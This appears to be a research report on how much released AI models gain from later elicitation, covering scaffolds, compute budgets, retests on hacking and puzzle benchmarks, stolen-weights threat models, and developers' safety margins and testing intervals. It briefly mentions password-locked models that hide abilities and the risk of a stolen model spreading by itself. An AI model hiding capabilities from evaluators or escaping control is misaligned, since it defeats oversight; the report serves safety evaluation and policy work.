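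Performance can also level off during long attempts at tasks where agents use tools. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found a plateau across several strategies for extending a single attempt. It did not test methods that condense the history. AISI used such methods throughout, which may explain part of the disagreement. More reasoning before each step does not necessarily help either. In *InfoOrgBench*, a higher reasoning setting used 12% more tokens and lowered the average score by 1.0 point, a difference that could be due to chance.

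Newer models generally gain more from large token budgets than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. On the cybersecurity tasks, almost every successive model gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. The newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and they did not always need fewer tokens. They also relied less on starting over, and the three newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

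The argument about theft concerns a model that stays fixed while newer ones appear, and results from the latest models overstate what a large token budget would add to an older one. The older models in the March study did improve with more tokens, but they made less use of them than the newer ones did. Better scaffolds could narrow the gap somewhat, but they are unlikely to close it if the model cannot plan or recover from its mistakes.

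### What large budgets cost

Running a model more than once can be cheap compared with testing it thoroughly. A user may need only one success, while a test needs many tasks and several attempts at each, which is one reason testers limit budgets. AISI describes a measure that Irregular proposed, the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $100 on average. The cost per success is high when the token budget for each run is very small, because few runs finish the task. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again when the extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

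AISI also expects large budgets to become more accessible after a model's release as the price per token falls. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, repeated in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of doctoral-level science in January 2025 at about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question.

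The cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that it falls by about 66% a quarter when the score is new and by 32% a quarter after two years, which is still an almost fivefold drop a year. Some of the decline may reflect developers tuning their models to well-known benchmarks.

More importantly for a fixed model, these estimates compare different models. A newer model did the same work as o3 for 1/700 of the cost, but o3 itself did not become that much cheaper to run. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses more than 21,000 posted prices to separate price changes for existing models from the effect of new ones. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at equal quality fell by about 40% a year, although the estimate is imprecise and the price did not fall at all in the last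 seven months. The price of the same model from one month to the next fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price.

At 7% a year, the price of a given model takes about ten years to halve. A user with a fixed sum to spend could then buy twice as much computation per task, which by the logarithmic rule would add about 5 points in AISI's example. Posted prices can differ from the cost of running a model, though. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes the fall in the cost of inference to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Better hardware would make old weights cheaper to run even if the seller never changed the price.

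A lower price per token also does not guarantee a lower price per completed task, because a model may use more tokens. Of three calculations of the quality-adjusted price per task from Zhu's data, two gave a rise and one gave a fall, and all were compatible with no change. The calculations use token counts from the summer of 2026, which Zhu also applied to earlier months, and cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they neither confirm nor refute the 13-fold decline.

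Evidence of rising costs comes mostly from the hardest tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the number of tokens AI systems generate per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years, as the tasks they could complete went from seconds of human work to hours. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agrees that the cost per task has risen sharply, but attributes this to longer tasks. It estimates that the leading models cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge for tasks of the length they complete half the time, and that this share has not grown as the models improved. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, also says that harder tasks often inherently need more steps.

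The two trends are compatible because a task that was difficult last year now costs less, while today's most difficult task costs more than last year's did. Someone with an old model benefits from the first trend only to the extent that the old weights become cheaper to run. The cost of the longest tasks that model can manage still rises with each extra step.

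## How much released models have gained in practice

The best evidence of what elicitation adds to a released model comes from testing the same weights twice, with better methods the second time. Such tests are rarer than they seem, because many well-known comparisons change the model along with the method. Most of the cleaner comparisons repeat the test only weeks or months later, so they provide little evidence about longer periods.

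### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much capability a modest effort at elicitation could add, and so how large a safety margin should be. It used 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as writing a small web server, repairing a faulty computer system or answering questions using web research. GPT-4 with only pretraining, in a basic scaffold that could run commands and code, succeeded at 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, reached 30% in the same scaffold.

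METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for tool calls and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose 8 points to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or about twice as large. Two well-known open-source agents running the same model did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold.

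Only part of this improvement happened after release. Anyone who had stolen GPT-4's weights when OpenAI launched it in March 2023 would already have had the benefit of the post-training done by then. The gains after release are METR's 8 points and whatever share of the first 25 came from OpenAI's update between March and June.

METR gave reasons its estimates could be too high. It chose tasks on which it expected these agents to differ, and included some groups of tasks only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at a few of them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version, so the 5% is probably too low and the jump to 30% too large.

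Other reasons suggest that larger gains were possible. The tasks were mostly ordinary ones that OpenAI may already have trained for, and there may be more room for easy gains on dangerous tasks. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. It didn't have the weights and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, which allowed one type of training and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. A thief would not face that restriction, so the 8-point gain is a better guide to what a customer could have gained than to what a thief could.

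METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

### Three kinds of gain

The same weights can score higher in a later test for three reasons. The early test may have missed a capability that methods known at the time would have revealed. Someone may have invented a better method since. Or the later testers may have used more computation.

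These three sources of improvement affect the argument about theft differently. When a weak test misses a capability, the model already had it at launch, and its developer could have found it by testing better. Extra computation was also available at launch to anyone willing to pay for it. Only a later method lets the same weights achieve more than anyone could have achieved with them at launch for the same money. In all three cases, a stolen copy is more capable than the developer's published scores suggest, but the gap keeps widening only if methods keep improving or computation gets cheaper.

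A researcher can separate the three by asking whether the method was already public at the time of the first test and how the old method performs with the larger budget. Most studies answer only one of these questions.

### Large gains on hacking exercises

Some of the largest gains come from cybersecurity exercises. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding flaws in small programs, and concluded that language models were far from doing this well. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because the model was shown a whole program and had to answer at once, without any written reasoning. They ran the same tests in a scaffold called Naptime, where the model could reason at length, use tools and have its answers checked automatically.

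Their headline results were a rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on one category of flaw, buffer overflow, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another, advanced memory corruption. They also reran the original prompt, up to 20 times per problem, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of repetition. The figures for memory corruption below come from a corrected version of the test:

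| Model and category | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, memory corruption | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

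GPT-4 Turbo's gain on buffer overflow came largely from a capability that a weak test had missed. The model did far better in one Naptime attempt than in 20 attempts with the original prompt. A Naptime attempt could run to 16 steps and so used more computation than a single reply, but repeating the original prompt would not have closed the gap, because every success with it was a partial solution and Glazunov and Brand expected such scores to level off around 0.50. They cite research from 2021 and 2022 on the value of written reasoning, so the main ideas behind Naptime were public well before Meta's test.

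The memory corruption result is less impressive than the headline figure suggests. The 0.24 was the best score any model achieved in Meta's paper, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16. Detecting crashes more reliably doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32 without any change to the prompt. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some problems had an unintended easy solution and removed it, which produced the figures in the table. After that change, one attempt in Naptime scored only slightly better than one with the original prompt. Most of the remaining gain appeared when the model had both the scaffold and 20 attempts.

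Palisade Research found a similarly large effect on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant must find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported solving 95% of the high-school-level exercises in InterCode-CTF. Earlier studies had reported 29% (with Google's Gemini 1.0), 40% (with GPT-4) and 72%. Because the studies used different models and excluded different exercises, these figures do not measure how much any one model improved.

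The paper does compare results for a single model, GPT-4o. With the original agent, the model solved 30% of the exercises with one attempt at each and 50% with ten. With Palisade's agent and five attempts, it solved 92%. (The 95% result required a second model, o1-preview, to write the plans.) Repeated attempts therefore added 20 points, and the new agent added another 42 with half as many attempts. Palisade also raised the limit on steps per attempt from 10 to 30, but its best agent still solved 77 exercises with the limit at 10, compared with 81 at 30.

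No single feature was decisive. When Turtayev and colleagues removed their changes to the agent one at a time, it solved between two and eight fewer exercises each time. The prompting strategy that helped most was older than GPT-4o, so this gain too came mainly from a capability that earlier testing had missed, and partly from extra computation. With the original agent, GPT-4o had even looked weaker than the older GPT-4, which solved 47% of the exercises with one attempt.

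Some of the answers may have been in the training data. When the agent was told to submit answers without solving the exercises, it still got nine right, and the researchers could not determine whether it had memorised any of them. Any memorised answers were available to GPT-4o in both tests, so they cannot fully explain its improvement, although more attempts gave it more chances to produce one.

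Palisade later took a different approach and let outside teams enter AI agents in hacking competitions. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that the researchers call the tendency of limited tests to underestimate AI systems the "evals gap" and recommend open competitions as a supplement to standard tests. Such a competition can show what good teams get out of current models, but measuring a gain also requires running the same models with the earlier methods.

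The experiment closest to a thief's position used an open-weight model, which the researchers could retrain as they liked. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on 36 of the InterCode exercises, and it solved 58% on average in a single attempt. They then tried to raise this score with 8 hours of computing on a high-end chip, costing less than $36, and no help from people or stronger models. They compared several methods, including repeated attempts, revised instructions and light training on the model's own successes. The best result was a success rate of over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

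Much of that gain came from using more computation. The baseline counts a single attempt, while the improved figure counts an exercise as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If every exercise had the same 58% chance, two independent attempts would solve 82%. Real exercises vary in difficulty, so plain repetition needs more than two attempts to reach that figure. Wei and colleagues found that revising the instructions after each failure worked better than plain repetition. Each further attempt added less. Repetition also requires a target the agent can reset. If a failed attempt has lasting effects, such as a locked account, the agent may get only one chance, and a small compute budget improves its results much less.

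### Games and mathematics in 2026

Recent models can still score far below their ability when a scaffold does not suit them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, normally tests every model in the same minimal scaffold, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write.

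When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize also tested it in a scaffold that preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history into a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% in the minimal scaffold and 99.9% in the other. These results come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is just as striking when the setting stays the same:

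| Reasoning setting | Minimal scaffold | Cost | Scaffold that preserves reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |

On games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens in the one that preserved its reasoning, so extra computation cannot explain the higher scores. A later invention cannot explain them either, since both tests appeared on launch day. A tester who had used only the minimal scaffold would have missed most of what the model could do in these games. ARC Prize had a good reason for using it, because a shared, simple scaffold makes models from different companies easier to compare, but that is a different purpose from finding out the most a model can do.

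OpenAI had already found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it retested the model after release (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The minimal scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages as the history grew. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products. It has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra make its explanation more credible.

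In August 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA reported another ARC-AGI-3 result. Using NVIDIA's AVO scaffold, Claude Opus 5 had completed all 183 levels of the benchmark's public games. AVO, which NVIDIA had first used to speed up software for its chips, has a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent stops making progress. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the same model a score of 30.16%. NVIDIA described this as a rise from 30% to 100% in its headline, but cautioned in the article that the two figures do not directly measure what AVO contributed. ARC Prize's figure does not come from the public games, and for lack of time it had tested Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting, which was not the one NVIDIA used. Opus 5 also completed the same public levels with another scaffold, VISTA, so the effect of scaffolds is probably large, though its size is unknown.

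In mathematics, a much larger system built mostly on the same model scored higher than the model in a standard scaffold. Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) uses many agents, mostly built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that work in parallel and review one another's results. Epoch AI tested it on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, whose problems resemble short research projects. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves so that Google's developers could not see them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Epoch AI's standard scaffold. It solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but failed on two that others had.

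The comparison mixes the effects of method and computation. Epoch AI's scaffold puts a hard limit on tokens, while the co-mathematician had no limit except 48 hours per problem. It could also call on Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system. Some of Google's examples from another set of problems suggest that the method helped. On a question about geometric tilings, the co-mathematician turned the problem into one that existing software could solve, and wrote and tested the program for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think, in scaffolds that made such programming difficult, both tried to solve it by theory alone. But without a run of Gemini 3.1 Pro that used as much computation, nobody can say how much of the 29-point difference came from better organisation and how much from more computation.

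### When a different scaffold changes little

Coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have had far more development work than most test scaffolds, so they might reveal a lot of capability that testers miss. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this. METR had measured the time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own general-purpose scaffolds. It then repeated the measurements with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

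Neither difference was statistically significant. To see how far the results depended on the particular tasks, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its data and compared the scaffolds in each. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex in 14.5%. To test whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed. This is consistent with McFadyen and colleagues, who found that larger budgets brought very small gains on software tasks.

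The products may not have performed at their best, because they are built for work with a person who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. METR thought that better instructions might improve results moderately, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better, though probably not by more than a factor of two. In earlier, less formal tests with other models, METR had not found major improvements either.

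Results are much more uneven across a larger set of models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed published results for 18 models, most of them tested in more than one scaffold. On some tests, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, one scaffold improved some models and made others worse. On a set of scientific programming tasks, the alternative scaffold helped nearly every model.

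These findings are consistent with METR's because the two studies started from different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues mostly measured gains over one general-purpose scaffold, and they acknowledge that a different baseline would change the results. Many of the better scaffolds had been designed for a specific test and may do less well elsewhere. METR's study had less room for improvement because it started from scaffolds that METR had developed over years and had already matched to the models. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in one of these scaffolds and GPT-5 in the other.

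### Sorting the cases

The table labels each retest with the kind of gain that best explains its result. Several results reflect more than one kind, and the labels are judgements based on the dates of the methods and the budgets involved.

| Case | Change in score | Most likely kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| METR: GPT-4, improved scaffold | 30% to 38%, not significant | Later method and extra computation |
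| Glazunov and Brand: GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.02 to 0.71 in one attempt, 1.00 in 20 | Missed capability, then extra computation |
| Glazunov and Brand: GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption | 0.26 in one attempt to 0.55 in 20 | Missed capability and extra computation together |
| Turtayev and colleagues: GPT-4o | 30% to 92% | Mostly missed capability, some extra computation |
| Wei and colleagues: Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 58% to over 81% | Mostly extra computation |
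| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% to 38.3% | Missed capability |
| ARC Prize: GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% to 98.6% | Missed capability |
| NVIDIA: Claude Opus 5 | 30% to 100%, on different sets of games | Unclear: missed capability, later method or extra computation |
| *AI co-mathematician*: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% to 48% | Later method and extra computation, with help from another system |
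| METR: Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, commercial scaffolds | No significant change | None |

Most of the large, well-measured gains came from capability that was missed at launch. Surprisingly few clearly came from a method developed later. METR's work on GPT-4 comes closest to a year of follow-up on one model, since its scaffolds roughly reflect a year of development, and it produced the smallest positive gain in the table. AVO and the co-mathematician look most like later inventions, but their comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the method.

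Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain of older enhancements, including the search-based agent LATS. LATS is a fairly clear case of a method developed after the model's release, although it also used far more computation per answer. Such later methods can also come from newer models that write scaffolds for older ones, as in the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini.

The large numbers are therefore weaker support than they appear for the first premise of the argument about theft, that publicly known methods improve and make the same weights more capable. The cases are convincing evidence that launch scores can be far too low, but they provide much less evidence about how quickly a well-tested model goes on to improve.

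### Why results from newer models do not carry over

A new scaffold usually first appears with a new model. If the pair outperforms an old model in an old scaffold, the improvement may come from the new model, the new scaffold or the way they work together. To know what the new scaffold does for the old model, someone has to run the old model in it.

The Naptime results show how large the mistake can be. Suppose Glazunov and Brand had tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo with the original prompt and GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime. On buffer overflow, the scores for one attempt would have been 0.01 and 0.71, an apparent gain of 0.70. Because they also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in Naptime, where it scored 0.04, the difference can be split:

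0.71 − 0.01 = (0.04 − 0.01) + (0.71 − 0.04) = 0.03 + 0.67

The scaffold raised the older model's score by only 0.03, and the other 0.67 came from replacing the model. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use such a scaffold, because it has to make a chain of correct tool calls and one error can spoil the attempt.

A failed transfer does not prove that the old model lacks the ability. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, also did poorly on buffer overflow in Naptime, scoring 0.26 after 20 attempts. When the researchers added one sentence stating the task's aim, its score rose as high as 0.72. They expected the same sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo. A scaffold built for a strong model may leave out something a weaker one needs, and someone who wants to use the old model can add it.

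Tests on a new model can also understate what a scaffold would add to an old one, because developers may have since trained the new model to do the same work unaided. METR's results with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 therefore do not show that Claude Code or Codex would add nothing to GPT-4.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, made the mistake of comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different scaffolds. With the minimal scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. The change of model therefore added about 55 points, and the better scaffold raised Astra's score by another 37. Sol's own gain from the better scaffold has to be measured separately, and OpenAI's retest found it to be 25 points on the public games.

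A RAND study of hacking by novices changed even more variables at once. In the original experiment, people without expertise struggled with a set of capture-the-flag challenges even with help from 2025 language models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, returned to the same challenges with Claude Code and newer Claude models, which solved each one in under an hour. This is good evidence of what a novice could do with AI by April 2026, which was RAND's question, but it doesn't show how the 2025 models would have performed in Claude Code.

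### When gains are large and when they are small

How much a released model's score later rises depends mostly on the quality of the first test. Scores rose most where the early set-up lacked something basic: written reasoning in Meta's test, suitable tools and a workable way to enter commands on InterCode, and a memory of earlier thinking on ARC-AGI-3. One such gap can make a model fail nearly every task in a set, so fixing it can raise the score from almost zero to almost perfect. Once testers use a competent scaffold, switching to another tends to change the score by a few points, as METR found in both 2024 and 2026.

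A scaffold helps most when a model is strong enough to use it but has not yet learned to do without it. Whether a model is at that stage depends on the task, which is why Astra could gain 36 points in unfamiliar games while leading models gained almost nothing from better scaffolds on routine software work.

Extra computation helps most where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded and the agent can start again. Hacking exercises and puzzle games meet both conditions, and FrontierMath meets at least the first because its problems have definite answers. All the large gains in the table come from tasks like these. A thief would have less reason to expect large gains on tasks where success is hard to check, such as giving sound medical advice.

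Percentage scores can also overstate or understate gains in capability. InterCode-CTF is a set of exercises for high-school students, so a score of 92% does not mean that GPT-4o could attack a defended company. Glazunov and Brand wrote that, even with Naptime, models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. When a model already scores near the maximum, a test leaves little room to measure further gains, even if a better method might help on harder problems.

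The published evidence probably overrepresents large effects, because a team that triples a score is more likely to report it than a team that tries five scaffolds and finds no difference. METR's null results are an exception. The large gains are therefore a poor guide to how much an average model will improve after release. They are more useful for estimating how far a careless launch test can understate a model's capability, which helps a developer decide how much to add to its own measurements.

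## How developers allow for later gains when they test

A model tested before release may score higher later, even with the same weights. Developers can allow for this in three ways. They can put serious effort into elicitation during the test, so that they miss little of what the model can already do. They can keep a safety margin by acting before the measured score reaches the level they consider dangerous. They can also repeat the tests at intervals, so that the margin only has to cover gains made before the next test.

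Strength in one of these practices can partly make up for weakness in another. A developer that tests thoroughly can leave a narrower margin for later gains, and one that tests often needs to predict those gains only a few months ahead.

### Getting the most out of the model during the test

METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines describe how to find most of a model's capability without trying every possible method. Testers first make a basic effort, then study the remaining failures and judge which ones somebody could easily fix.

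The basic effort is fairly demanding. Testers fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent. They let it reason in writing and give it a command line and a way to handle tasks too long for its context window. If they have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use the one that scores highest. They do all this on practice tasks and keep separate tasks for the final test, because a scaffold tuned to the test tasks would make the model look more capable than it is.

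After the final test, testers read the record of every failed attempt and look for the cause. If the cause has an easy fix that would work for almost any task, as with a bug that cuts off the instructions, they fix it and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. If there is no obvious fix, as when the model struggles to use information from earlier in a long task, they count the attempt as a failure, provided they made an honest attempt to solve the problem on the practice tasks. If a fix would help with some tasks and harm others, METR lets testers either correct the failure in the final test or work on it only in the practice tasks.

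Refusals count as easy to fix, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. A model that fails a dangerous task only because it refuses therefore gets the same score as one that does the task. This is the right way to measure the risk from theft, since a thief can fine-tune the weights too.

Suppose a model completes 27 of 100 test tasks, and the testers find that eight of the failures came from refusals and formatting errors. If they count these as successes, the score rises to 35%. METR acknowledges that this method can overestimate capability, because an attempt that stopped early over a formatting error might have failed later through lack of ability. It can also underestimate capability if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a recognisable failure. The work is labour-intensive, though METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish it within a month.

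The guidelines include a way to check the testers as well. Researchers can train a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If testers cannot bring out the hidden ability, their elicitation is too weak.

At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their safety margin is wide enough. METR suggests checking both claims later by asking another team to beat the score and comparing the model's actual performance with the forecast. Developers that did this would produce before-and-after evidence, which is now scarce.

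### How long a margin lasts

Suppose the developer of this model considers it dangerous once it can complete 50% of the test tasks. Its measured score is 35%, which leaves a margin of 15 percentage points. If better methods add 3 points a month, the model would reach the danger level after 15 / 3 = 5 months. If the next result comes after six months, the model could be above that level for a month without the developer knowing.

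The developer can work backwards to find the highest score it should accept:

highest acceptable score = danger level − (monthly gain × months until the next result)

With a six-month wait, this is 50 − 18 = 32%, so a model at 35% already needs stronger protections or an earlier re-test. Other waiting times give these limits:

| Months until the next result | Margin needed (points) | Highest acceptable score |
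|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 41% |
| 5 | 15 | 35% |
| 6 | 18 | 32% |
| 7 | 21 | 29% |
| 12 | 36 | 14% |

A developer should choose the row by when it will have the new result. If a re-test begins after six months and takes another month, the developer should use the row for seven months.

The example assumes that the measured score is exact and that gains arrive steadily. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, each score was uncertain by about 6 points. If the true score in the example were 41%, the margin would last only three months. Gains can also come in jumps. When Palisade Research gave GPT-4o a better agent for hacking exercises, the model's score rose by 42 points, more than any margin in the table.

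Now suppose a thief copies the weights a month after the first test. If the model scores 50% on a re-test five months after the first, the developer can tighten the safeguards on the version it serves, but it cannot change the stolen copy. If gains continue at the same rate, the stolen copy will reach 53% six months after the first test and 71% after a year.

For the served model, the margin only has to last until the next round of tests. METR (2024) also wanted margins to cover stolen copies, and that margin would have to last for as long as anyone might want to use the copy. At 3 points a month, even a model that started at zero would reach the danger level in less than 17 months, so the developer would have to rely on preventing theft.

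Slower gains would make a margin far more useful. METR's improved scaffolds for GPT-4, which reflected roughly a year of development, added 8 points. At that rate, a 15-point margin would last almost two years, although METR's result is uncertain enough that the margin could last much less or much more time.

### How Anthropic changed its test intervals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2023. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools (Anthropic, 2023). Effective compute is roughly the computation needed to train an equally capable model without any improvements in technique.

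The company also aimed for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. A model that only just passed one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5 below the danger level. New elicitation methods could easily use up that remaining margin. Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains above 5 for most of the enhancements they studied, at least on tests where the enhancements worked well. Only methods that the testers had not already used could reduce the margin.

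In this version, Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if extra training and elicitation could make it so for less than 1% of the cost of its original training, whether or not the released model would refuse to help. Its stated reason was that someone might steal the model and fine-tune it. Anthropic also saw a small risk that later advances in elicitation could let a stolen model at the next level of danger survive and spread by itself, since nobody could say how large those advances would be.

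The policy also covered released models that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering such a model to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks and, in an emergency, add safeguards. It expected that the safety margin would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval from three months to six. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or once six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much those methods added to a model's capabilities. The assessment would ideally take about a month.

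To pass, a model had to be unlikely to reach a dangerous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic left headroom in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and improved it, but did not say how much and called such effects very difficult to estimate. It also replaced the fixed factor of six with informal forecasts, because the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure.

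Anthropic (2026) says it lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline, and its teams had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. Its review also found that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers.

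A longer interval between tests can be safer if it makes the tests thorough enough. Suppose a rushed test misses 10 points of capability and a thorough one misses none. If a model gains 3 points a month and gets a rushed test every three months, it can end up 10 + 9 = 19 points above its last measured score. With a thorough test every six months, it can end up at most 18 points above. If the rushed test misses fewer than 9 points, testing every three months is safer.

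Critics doubted that Anthropic had clearly committed itself even to six months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. In the comments, the post's author added that if Anthropic checked every two months, it might find nothing due after five and a half months and not check again until seven and a half. The author accepted that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, but wanted wording that outsiders could hold the company to.

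The author considered six months between tests acceptable at the time, but not once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. The author thought it would then be safer to test the final version of each model before release, but conceded that this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush their tests. Anthropic had raised the same objection to short intervals.

People also disagreed about how much the tests had missed. Anthropic had called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, but in an earlier report on Claude 3 it had expected that testers had missed a substantial amount of capability. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that the tests had missed a significant amount, but that the model was too far below the danger level for this to matter. The post's author agreed with the second point. The safety margin had made up for weak elicitation,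 which works only while models remain well below the danger level.

By February 2026 that distance had shrunk in at least one area. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

### What triggers a new report today

Anthropic rewrote the policy again that month. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had previously committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the overall risk depends on all leading developers, so one that slowed down alone would fall behind the others.

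Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of using a fixed safety margin or a trigger based on accumulated elicitation methods. The report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public and some that it uses only internally. For each model, the report gives test results, describes its protections and assesses the remaining risk.

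Between these reports, Anthropic must analyse a single model separately in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. In the second case, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

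Neither event covers an old model that becomes more capable because someone invents a better scaffold. Anthropic could choose to publish an analysis, but the policy would let it wait for the next regular report. A report only has to be complete as of 30 days before publication, so a method that appeared just after that cutoff could go almost seven months without a published analysis.

Anthropic covers older models again in its regular reports, but it can leave out a model it has withdrawn from public use, unless the model remains in internal use and poses unusually high risks. A thief could keep using and improving a copy of a withdrawn model long after the company stopped reporting on it.

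### Other companies and the law

Repeat testing is common in other companies' policies. In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve policies covered when or how often to test, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Tests typically take place during training, before release and after it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also stated in their policies that they intend to draw out a model's full capabilities.

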